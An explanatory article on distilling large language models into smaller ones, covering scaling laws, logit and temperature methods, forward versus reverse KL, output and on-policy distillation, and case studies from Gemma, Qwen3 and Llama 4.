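# Distillation of Large AI Models into Smaller Ones, and Whether Large Models Must Come First

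## What distillation is, and three questions about large models

Distillation is a machine learning method in which one model, the student, trains on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and so cheaper to run, and the aim is to keep as much of the teacher's ability as the smaller size allows. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use distillation widely. It is one reason cheap models can now do what only expensive ones could a year or two ago, and it raises the question of whether small models could have become this good if nobody had trained large ones first.

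Google released Gemma 4, a family of freely downloadable models, on 2 April 2026. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) presented it as the foundation for the next models on Android phones. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, computes with 2.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team judged E2B roughly equal to Gemma 3 27B, a model from about a year earlier with 27 billion parameters.

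| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| MMLU Pro (questions across many subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU (similar questions in many languages) | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Tau2 airline (customer-service tasks) | 31.0 | 39.0 |

The two models are less closely matched than the headline comparison suggests. E2B stores 5 billion parameters, about half of them in lookup tables that need little arithmetic, so by storage it is about a fifth the size of the older model rather than a tenth. It also took these tests in a "thinking mode", writing out its reasoning before each answer. Gemma 3 27B has no such mode, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemma 4* (2026). E2B's clearest gains are in mathematics and programming,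 where written reasoning helps most, and it trails on the broad question sets. With thinking switched off, the results on tests with long documents are mixed. E2B scores 50.5 against Gemma 3 27B's 8.6 at retrieving passages, but 15.4 against 41.0 at translating English into Kalamang, a language with few speakers, with half a grammar book to consult.

Another pair of models avoids that mismatch because both reason before they answer. In *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, 32 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model with about 120 billion total parameters, has 33 points, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Open-Source Speed Demon*. The one-point difference means little because the index changes between versions, but the two models are clearly in the same range.

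It is harder to establish how much larger models contributed to E2B. Google trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so the older and larger model in the comparison also had a teacher, which Google did not name. For Gemma 4, the Gemma Team describes both main stages of training as similar to those of Gemma 3 but does not mention distillation. E2B therefore probably had a teacher too, but this is an inference. Distillation is better documented for VibeThinker-3B, a model of 3 billion parameters from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 94.3 on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. They state that it trained on worked solutions from "strong teacher models", which they do not name, and concede that it still lags on tests that need a lot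 of knowledge.

### How a language model learns, and what it costs

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary (262,000 tokens in Gemma 4) a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. The loss, which measures how far off the model is, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of one quarter, and falls to 0.69 at a probability of one half.

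Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. Pretraining without a teacher is called supervised pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check or that people prefer. Distillation can be used at either stage. During pretraining, the student can learn to match the teacher's probability for each possible next token, instead of learning from the single token that appears in the text. Google describes this method in *Gemma 2* (2024) and also used it for Gemma 3. During post-training, the student can train on text that the teacher wrote, as VibeThinker-3B did.

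Researchers measure the expense of all this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. That is the cost of running it. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text

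C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train. Running it afterwards takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Use overtakes training as an expense once the model has processed 3 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training text, and this multiple is the same for a model of any size, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D.

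Both rules are approximations. They leave out the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, which grows with document length. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these N should count only the active parameters.

The compute needed for an answer depends on the answer's length as well as the model's size. By the 2N rule, E2B can generate almost twelve tokens with the compute Gemma 3 27B uses for one, so it can do much more thinking and still use less compute. Sometimes a small model generates so many tokens that it loses this advantage. Qwen3.5 9B generated about 260 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, by Artificial Analysis' count, while the largest Qwen3.5 model generated 86 million. The larger model has 397 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active for each token, so the small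 model used about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the large one 2.9 × 10¹⁸. The small model still needs less memory, since in compressed form it fits into about 6 gigabytes, which a laptop has.

### Scaling laws, and why firms overtrain small models

Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict it. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues made standard in 2022 has three terms:

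L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor on the loss, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can always predict which of several sensible words a writer will choose. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Adding parameters or text brings diminishing returns. If α is one third, for example, halving the parameter penalty takes eight times as many parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, which fit the paper's own runs better, but the terms keep the same meaning.

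With N fixed, more text shrinks only the third term of the formula, so the loss approaches a limit of E + A/N^α, however much text is added. But the constants apply to one way of training on one kind of data. Better text or a better architecture changes them and therefore the limit. A small model from 2026 can therefore match a larger one from 2025 without contradicting any scaling law. We cannot tell from the match alone how much of the improvement came from a teacher.

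For a fixed amount of compute, the formula also gives the best division between size and text. Substituting D = C/6N and minimising the loss over N gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that, at the best point, a slightly larger model and a slightly longer training run would be equally good uses of the next bit of compute. A model at this point is compute-optimal. If α and β are about equal, N and D should grow in step, and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

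The 8-billion-parameter model above was trained on 125 tokens per parameter, well past that point. The same 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would have trained a compute-optimal model of 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and that model would have reached a lower loss. But it would need 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for every token it processes, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for the smaller model. After 2 trillion tokens of use, the extra compute equals that of the whole training run. Firms that expect heavy use therefore train the smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal rule advises. Such a model is called overtrained, which here means only that it was trained past the compute-optimal point.

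Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, or about 520 per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter version on 1,000 per parameter, and the 1-billion version on 2,000. These ratios are far above the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, though the comparison is rough because the rule comes from supervised pretraining and these models had a teacher. A model's size limits how much overtraining can improve it, and each further trillion tokens helps less than the last. Busbridge and colleagues present distillation as a possible way to produce a student that matches an overtrained model with less training compute.

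### Where distillation came from

The idea is older than large language models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published "Model Compression". The most accurate predictors were often ensembles, collections of hundreds or thousands of models that vote on each answer. Ensembles were too big and slow for many uses, so the three researchers had one label a large stock of examples and trained a single small neural network on the labels. The *‘knowledge distillation’ directory* on gwern.net, a long bibliography of the subject, has only one entry dated earlier, a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber on compressing sequences.

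Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its present name in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015). They trained the student to match all the probabilities the teacher produced, softened by a setting called temperature, rather than only its top answer. Dean, now Google's chief AI scientist, recalled the motive in an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. His group had 300 million images and found that specialist models, such as one for mammals and another for indoor scenes, did much better together than a single general model. But serving perhaps fifty models to users was impractical, so the group distilled them into one. Today, he said, a single much larger model usually replaces the fifty specialists.

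In both early cases the large system already existed, and the researchers wanted a model that took less computation to run. They were less concerned with whether anyone could have built the small model without the large one.

### History, cost and necessity

Dean said in the same interview that to get a highly capable model of modest size "you have to have the frontier model", meaning the most capable one of its day. This is trivially true if he only meant that distillation requires an existing teacher. He could also have meant that good small models can't be made any other way. Google's own practice is weak evidence for that, because Google has had large models to distil from all along and had little reason to find out how well it could do without them. There are three different questions here, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

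The history question is whether a given small model drew on a larger one. It may have trained on the larger model's probabilities, or on text that the larger model wrote, graded or selected. Training records answer this question when developers publish them. VibeThinker-3B's records show that stronger models wrote part of its training text. For Gemma 4 E2B, the available records allow only a likely guess.

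The compute question is whether training a large model and distilling it into a small one takes less compute overall than training a small model to the same ability directly. The total for distillation must include training the teacher, running it to produce the signal, and training the student. If the teacher has several students or other uses, the compute for training it is shared among them.

The necessity question is whether developers could have made a small model of the same size and ability, at any cost, if nobody had ever trained a larger one. If they could have done so directly, even at a hundred times the cost, then large models did not have to come first.

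If large models were necessary for some ability, every small model with that ability must have been made with help from one, and there would be no other method whose cost could be compared. The fact that many small models had such help does not prove that they needed it. One model of the same size and ability, made without help from a larger model, would be enough to show that the help was unnecessary.

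Suppose a restaurant makes a dish 200 times before it is satisfied, then prints the recipe. A home cook who follows the recipe succeeds on her third attempt, but would have needed 60 attempts on her own. The answer on history is yes, because her dish owes something to the restaurant, but the answer on necessity is no, because she could have got there without it. Whether the restaurant's route takes fewer attempts overall depends on how many people use the recipe. With one cook, it takes 203 attempts against 60. With four, it takes 212 against 240, and every further cook adds to the saving. Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where training a teacher for only one student uses more compute than it saves.

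The parallel rests on the assumption that sixty attempts are enough, which settles the necessity question in advance. For a small language model without a teacher, the number of attempts needed has to be found by experiment, and some abilities may be out of reach after any number of attempts.

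## Training a small model on a large model's probabilities

In logit distillation, the student trains on the probability the teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary, usually alongside the token that comes next in the text. Both models process the same passage. At each position, the teacher produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The student produces its own probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters to bring them closer to the teacher's probabilities, while the teacher's parameters normally stay fixed. Because the models are compared at every position, a passage of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 comparisons.

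Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the vocabulary has only four words. The teacher gives "cup" a logit of 4, "mug" 2, "pot" 1 and "sink" 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. If the text continues with "mug", supervised pretraining treats "mug" as right and the other three words as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that "cup" was more likely than "mug" and that "pot" makes more sense than "sink".

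### The mixed loss

Developers usually combine the two signals. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combined loss as

(1 − α) × language-modelling loss + α × KL(teacher, student)

The language-modelling loss is the loss used in supervised pretraining. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The weight α runs from 0, which is supervised pretraining, to 1, where the text still supplies the context but its next token does not affect the loss.

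The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits shows the effect most clearly. For the language-modelling loss, the slope is the student's probability minus a target, which is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. For the KL term, the target is the teacher's probability. The mixed loss therefore moves the student towards a weighted average of the two targets. With α at one half and "mug" in the text, that average is 0.56 for "mug" and 0.42 for "cup".

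The loss keeps the text's own token, even though the teacher's distribution is much richer, because the teacher is sometimes wrong and a small student can't match it exactly anyway. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) found that it helped if the student's unavoidable errors leaned towards the correct answer. Lu and Liu found similar results with language models. They tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and found that training on the teacher alone was generally worse than a mixture, although the best α tended to be higher with stronger teachers.

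### Temperature

A good teacher model often gives one answer nearly all the probability, so the rest of its distribution hardly affects the loss. In Hinton and colleagues' handwritten-digit example, a network might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another image of a 2, the probabilities might be reversed. Their ratio shows which of the two digits the image resembles more, but both are too small to affect training much.

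Developers fix this by dividing all the logits, both the teacher's and the student's, by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At temperature 2, the four words for the tea get 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. Their order is unchanged, but "cup" is now about 7 times as likely as "sink" instead of 55 times. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. A higher temperature also shrinks the slopes of the teacher's part of the loss by a factor of roughly T², so developers multiply that part by T² to keep its weight relative to the text's part about the same.

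If T is very high, the method turns into something simpler. At temperature 10 the four probabilities are 0.31, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21, and the gaps between them are nearly proportional to the gaps between the logits. Hinton and colleagues showed that the slope for each of the student's logits then approaches

(z − v) / (N × T²)

where z is the student's logit, v is the teacher's and N is the number of possible answers. This holds if both sets of logits average zero. It is the same slope, up to a constant, that the student would get from minimising the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. Caruana and his collaborators had trained small models that way in their work on compressing ensembles, so their method is a special case of distillation.

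Matching logits gives very unlikely answers the same weight as plausible ones. That could be a drawback, because the teacher's training barely constrained its logits for the unlikely answers, and they may be mostly noise. In the digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a student much too small to copy everything can do better by ignoring the least likely answers.

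### Forward and reverse KL

The mixed loss uses forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and weights each token by the student's probability. Both are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice between them matters only when the student doesn't match the teacher exactly.

Suppose a teacher completes "She moved to" with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.49, and leaves 0.01 for each of the two mixed-up names. The student is too small to make its second word depend on its first. It can spread its probability evenly or settle on one city:

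| | New York | Los Angeles | New Angeles | Los York | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Student that settles | 0.95 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

Among all students with this limitation, the one that spreads has the lowest forward KL, and the one that settles has the lowest reverse KL (tied with its mirror image, which settles on Los Angeles). Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher often produces. The student that spreads avoids this penalty, but half of its outputs are cities that don't exist. Reverse KL penalises a student for giving probability to outputs the teacher almost never produces, and becomes infinite if the teacher gives any of those outputs zero probability, as *On-Policy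 or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out. The student that settles is nearly always right, but it almost never produces Los Angeles. *KDFP* (2026) describes the same trade-off in practice, where reverse KL produces students that can be specific and accurate but may lack diversity.

Forward KL also makes a student less certain than its teacher. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the table, it is 0.79 for the teacher and 1.39 for the student that spreads. The difference, 0.60, equals the student's forward KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves that forward KL inflates entropy in this way for any student that can rescale its logits, as standard language models can.

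Recent work on language models tends to prefer reverse KL and often reports better results with it. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the usual intuition about spreading and settling does not fully explain the size of the advantage. Luong and Chen offered another explanation in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), which is that most of those comparisons had left the temperature at 1. They repeated the comparison at higher temperatures on two older model families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. The scores below are averages over three sets of instructions and measure how closely the wording of the student's answers matches reference answers.

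| Teacher and student | Forward KL, T = 1 | Forward KL, higher T | Reverse KL, T = 1 | Reverse KL, higher T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 0.1 billion | 19.70 | 25.53 | 23.21 | 23.70 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion | 25.00 | 29.08 | 25.17 | 28.63 |

Reverse KL works better than forward KL at temperature 1 but worse at higher temperatures. Luong and Chen argue that raising the temperature changes the target under forward KL, because the student must match the softened probabilities. Under reverse KL, the gradients depend on the differences between the two models' logits, and temperature mainly rescales them. At very high temperatures, both methods become logit matching, so they no longer differ.

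The GPT-2 results fit this account well. The OPT results fit it less well, since reverse KL gained almost as much from temperature as forward KL did, and the final gap between them is under half a point. No teacher in the experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, and no student trained on text it had written itself, as students often do in newer methods. The experiments show that comparisons at temperature 1 were unfair to forward KL, but they don't establish that forward KL is the better choice for current models. *Internalize the Temperature*, also from June 2026, says that researchers have reached no consensus.

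### Hidden states and joint training

A student can also learn from the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and that later layers build on. FitNets, a method that Romero and colleagues published in 2015, trains the student to reproduce some of these lists as well as the teacher's output. The student's layers are usually narrower than the teacher's, so the method adds a small learned conversion between the two and penalises the remaining difference. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the benefit as additional supervision at the hidden layers. However, someone has to decide which layer of the student corresponds to which layer of the teacher, and a small network should not necessarily organise its computation like a large one.

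Teacher and student can also train at the same time. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, describes an early version with no large network. Ten small networks trained separately on handwritten digits made about 158 test errors each. When the ten trained together, each learning to match both the correct labels and the group's average prediction, they made 126 errors each.

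Meta used joint training at a far larger scale for its Llama 4 models. It "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth during pretraining, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Maverick has 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for any token. Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion, with 288 billion active. The loss compared Maverick's predictions with both the text's actual tokens and Behemoth's probabilities, and the relative weight of the two changed during training.

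Meta trained Behemoth and Maverick together to save compute. By the rules of thumb in the previous section, running Behemoth takes about 576 billion FLOP per token, while training Maverick takes about 102 billion. Producing the targets separately would have taken more than five times as much compute as training the student. But Behemoth had to process most of the same text for its own training anyway, which produced the probabilities as a by-product. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for the extra data it added to the student's training.

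Meta was still training Behemoth when it released Maverick in April 2025. By May, Meta had reportedly delayed Behemoth's release (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Fortune). According to Analytics India Magazine, the New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of "poor internal performance". Meta had still not released it in April 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*).

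The history of Llama 4 is clear, since by Meta's own account Maverick drew on a much larger model. But the case provides little evidence about cost or whether the larger model was necessary. Meta claimed "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but published neither figures nor a comparison with a Maverick trained alone. Meta's other claims about Llama 4 also call for caution, because Williams reports that Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit".

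### Why the teacher's probabilities help

Hinton and colleagues gave three reasons why a student learns more from a teacher's probabilities ("soft targets") than from correct answers alone ("hard targets"). The reasons overlap, and some have better evidence than others.

One reason soft targets may help is that each example carries more information. With N possible answers, a hard target supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is 18 bits for a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. A soft target supplies a probability for every token. If this matters, a student trained on soft targets should need fewer examples. Hinton and colleagues tested this on a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters. Trained with hard targets on all the data, about 2,000 hours of speech, it correctly classified 58.9 per cent of test frames (short slices of sound). With hard targets on 3 per cent of the data, its accuracy peaked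 at 44.5 per cent and then fell. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0 per cent using the same 3 per cent.

This effect is very large, but it depended on the other 97 per cent of the data. The teacher had trained on that data, and its probabilities conveyed some of what it had learned to the student. The teacher was the same size as the student, however, so this kind of benefit does not require a larger model.

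A second reason is that soft targets are less noisy. Suppose the right probability for "mug" is 0.11. Each occurrence of the sentence in the text gives the student only one word, which is "mug" about one time in nine, so estimating the probability to within about a percentage point would take roughly a thousand occurrences. The teacher supplies its estimate at once, but if that estimate is wrong, the student copies the error.

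There is less direct evidence for this. Hinton and colleagues stated that soft targets make the slopes vary less from one example to the next and so allow faster learning, but they did not test this separately. Lu and Liu found suggestive evidence when they trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters with a teacher of the same size that had seen the same amount of text, and so was no stronger than the student would have been alone. The student's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) still improved by 1.0 per cent on the kind of text it trained on and by 3.5 per cent on other kinds. Less noise in the slopes would explain this improvement, but the teacher was trained on a different random sample from the same pool of text, so it may also have passed on something from passages the student never saw.

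The remaining reason is that soft targets show which answers resemble each other. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake one for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues call such information "dark knowledge". To test for it, they removed every 3 from a student's training images, so that all it could learn about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. The student still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors came from a constant that made "3" too unlikely for every image. When the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. They chose the increase that worked best on the test images, so that figure is somewhat inflated, but changing one constant could not have taught the student what a 3 looks like.

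The digit experiment is the best evidence for any of the three reasons, but its task has only ten possible answers. A language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens, many of them near-synonyms, so similarities between answers could matter even more, though the experiment doesn't measure how much.

### Access to the probabilities

Google has documented logit distillation for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Meta for Llama 4 Maverick. Both companies have large models of their own, which matters because the method needs the teacher's probabilities at every position of the training text. Getting them requires running the teacher directly or using a service that returns its full distribution. Someone who receives only the teacher's text sees one chosen token per position, and would have to sample the same position many times to estimate a single probability. Matching hidden states requires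 even more access, because the developer has to read the teacher's internal layers.

The two models also need compatible vocabularies, as *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) specifies. If the teacher has one token for "teacup" and the student splits the word in two, the entries in their lists of probabilities don't match. Storing the teacher's probabilities is also difficult because there are so many. At 2 bytes per number, storing 262,000 probabilities for each of the 14 trillion tokens that Gemma 3 27B trained on would take about 7 million terabytes. A developer therefore has to run the teacher alongside the student or keep only a small part of each distribution.

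Text generated by a teacher is much easier to get and store than the teacher's probabilities, and a student can train on it even if its vocabulary differs from the teacher's. Lu and Liu observe that recent industrial models rely mainly on such text.

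## Training a small model on text that a large model writes or grades

In output distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. During post-training, the developer usually collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The loss is the same as in supervised pretraining, with the teacher's answers as the text.

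The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team produced examples of long written reasoning to prepare its flagship models for reinforcement learning. The team gathered problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a reference answer or test cases. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, helped remove problems that were hard to check and problems it could already solve without reasoning. Another model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that had wrong final answers, were repetitive, appeared to be guesses, switched languages or ended in a summary that contradicted the reasoning.

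This filtering lets the student train on better answers than the teacher usually gives. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of five, sixteen attempts will include at least one correct solution 97 per cent of the time, and the student trains only on the correct ones. This works best where a program can check the answer, and less well for essays or advice.

### What the text leaves out, and why a little can be enough

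Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* points out that, with enough samples, a student trained on the teacher's text would reach the same result as one trained on the teacher's probabilities. But with one sampled token at each position, the student gets a noisier signal than it would from the probabilities.

Companies may also hide part of the text. The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that the providers of the first reasoning models obscured the written reasoning to make copying harder. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) proposes a way around this: ask the teacher for a brief solution, then use further queries to get it to expand that solution. The student trains on the resulting explanation without access to the hidden reasoning.

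A student model can't learn everything about its own limits from a teacher's answers, even good ones. If the teacher declines a question because it doesn't know the answer, the student learns to decline similar questions, even those it could answer. According to the essay on training data, imitation can't solve this because text from another model doesn't reflect what the student has learned.

Even so, output distillation can work with far less text than pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student then solved 60 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024. By the 6N rule, the fine-tuning compute corresponds to roughly 8 billion tokens. Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many.

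So little text can be enough because pretraining has already taught the student language, facts and some mathematics, and fine-tuning mainly makes useful behaviour more likely. Copying a good method is also easier than discovering one. But after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the student's score rose only with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The Lab estimated that reaching 70 per cent by adding prompts would take about 2 million of them.

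### Errors the teacher never makes

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

If a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake at each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Suppose the student writes 7 × 8 = 54. If the teacher always multiplied correctly, the training text contains no example of noticing and correcting that mistake. The student may build on the wrong number, and its answer may become less and less like the text it was trained on. Reasoning text sometimes includes the teacher's corrections of its own mistakes, which probably helps, but a small model will make mistakes that a larger one does not.

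The problem worsens as answers get longer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites it as a reason not to rely on fine-tuning with teacher-written text when one model has to work across many fields.

### Having the teacher grade the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. In reinforcement learning, a model's "policy" is how it chooses its next action, which here is its next token. Thinking Machines Lab traces the idea to DAgger, a 2010 method by Ross et al. in which an expert evaluates the situations a learner reaches. Agarwal et al. and Gu et al. each applied the idea to language models in 2023.

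Generalised knowledge distillation, a method from Agarwal and colleagues, trains the student on a mix of its own text and text from a fixed dataset. The share of text the student writes, λ, can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. Developers can compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's using forward or reverse KL divergence, or a mixture of the two. MiniLLM, a method from Gu and colleagues, uses reverse KL.

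1. The student answers a prompt, choosing each token according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the answer in one pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student chose.
3. The score for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

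Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The student gives "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "sink" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.83 and 0.02, as before. If the student writes "cup", the score is +0.51, and if it writes "sink", the score is −2.30. The average score over everything the student might write is minus the reverse KL divergence, so raising the average brings the student closer to the teacher in the contexts that the student's own text creates, including those that follow its mistakes.

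Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a 4-billion-parameter student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its lowest scores to tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. It did not give the wrong final answer a low score, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written.

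Like logit distillation, on-policy distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities. It also requires a student that already produces good approaches some of the time, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. Developers therefore usually begin with output distillation, which can introduce new behaviour, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

### One reward or a thousand scores

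Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it often gives only one reward for each answer. Suppose a student writes a solution of 1,000 tokens, makes a mistake at token 400 and gets the wrong result. A program that checks the result gives a reward of zero. A pass-or-fail reward like this carries at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and only 0.47 bits if the student solves one such problem in ten. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update treats all 1,000 tokens alike, including the 399 correct ones before the mistake. Training therefore needs many attempts to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

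On-policy distillation gives the same answer 1,000 scores, one for each token. If the student gave token 400 a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.01, that token's score is −3.69. Scores are close to zero where the two models agree, so the update has most of its effect near the mistake.

A thousand scores are not a thousand times as useful as one, since most will be small and many will overlap. To measure the benefit, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The Lab estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it also worked with shorter answers and fewer answers per step.

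In another test, the student trained on only one mathematics problem, writing 5,120 answers to it, and came close to the teacher's AIME 2024 score. Reinforcement learning on a single problem often leads a model to memorise the answer, but here the student had to match the teacher's probabilities throughout its reasoning.

Both tests unusually favoured distillation, because the teacher was a slightly altered version of the student. The developer also had to pay for reinforcement learning before there was a skill to distil. The results show how cheaply a model can acquire a skill that another model already has.

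### The Qwen3 comparison

The Qwen team used both kinds of distillation to make its smaller Qwen3 models. Only the flagships went through the full post-training process, which had four stages, two of them reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, went through what the team calls strong-to-weak distillation. The team first trained them on text from larger models, written both with and without reasoning. The smaller models then generated their own answers and were trained to match the probabilities of one of two teachers, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The team reports that this took a tenth as many GPU hours as the four-stage process (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

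To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first phase and trained it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
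| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores on every test with about a tenth of the GPU hours. For someone who already has the teacher, this is strong evidence in its favour. But the hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows the compute needed to train an additional student, not the total for the whole process.

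The Qwen team also argues that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. It measured the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged at 90.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3 and 86.7. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was one extra problem in each, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion.

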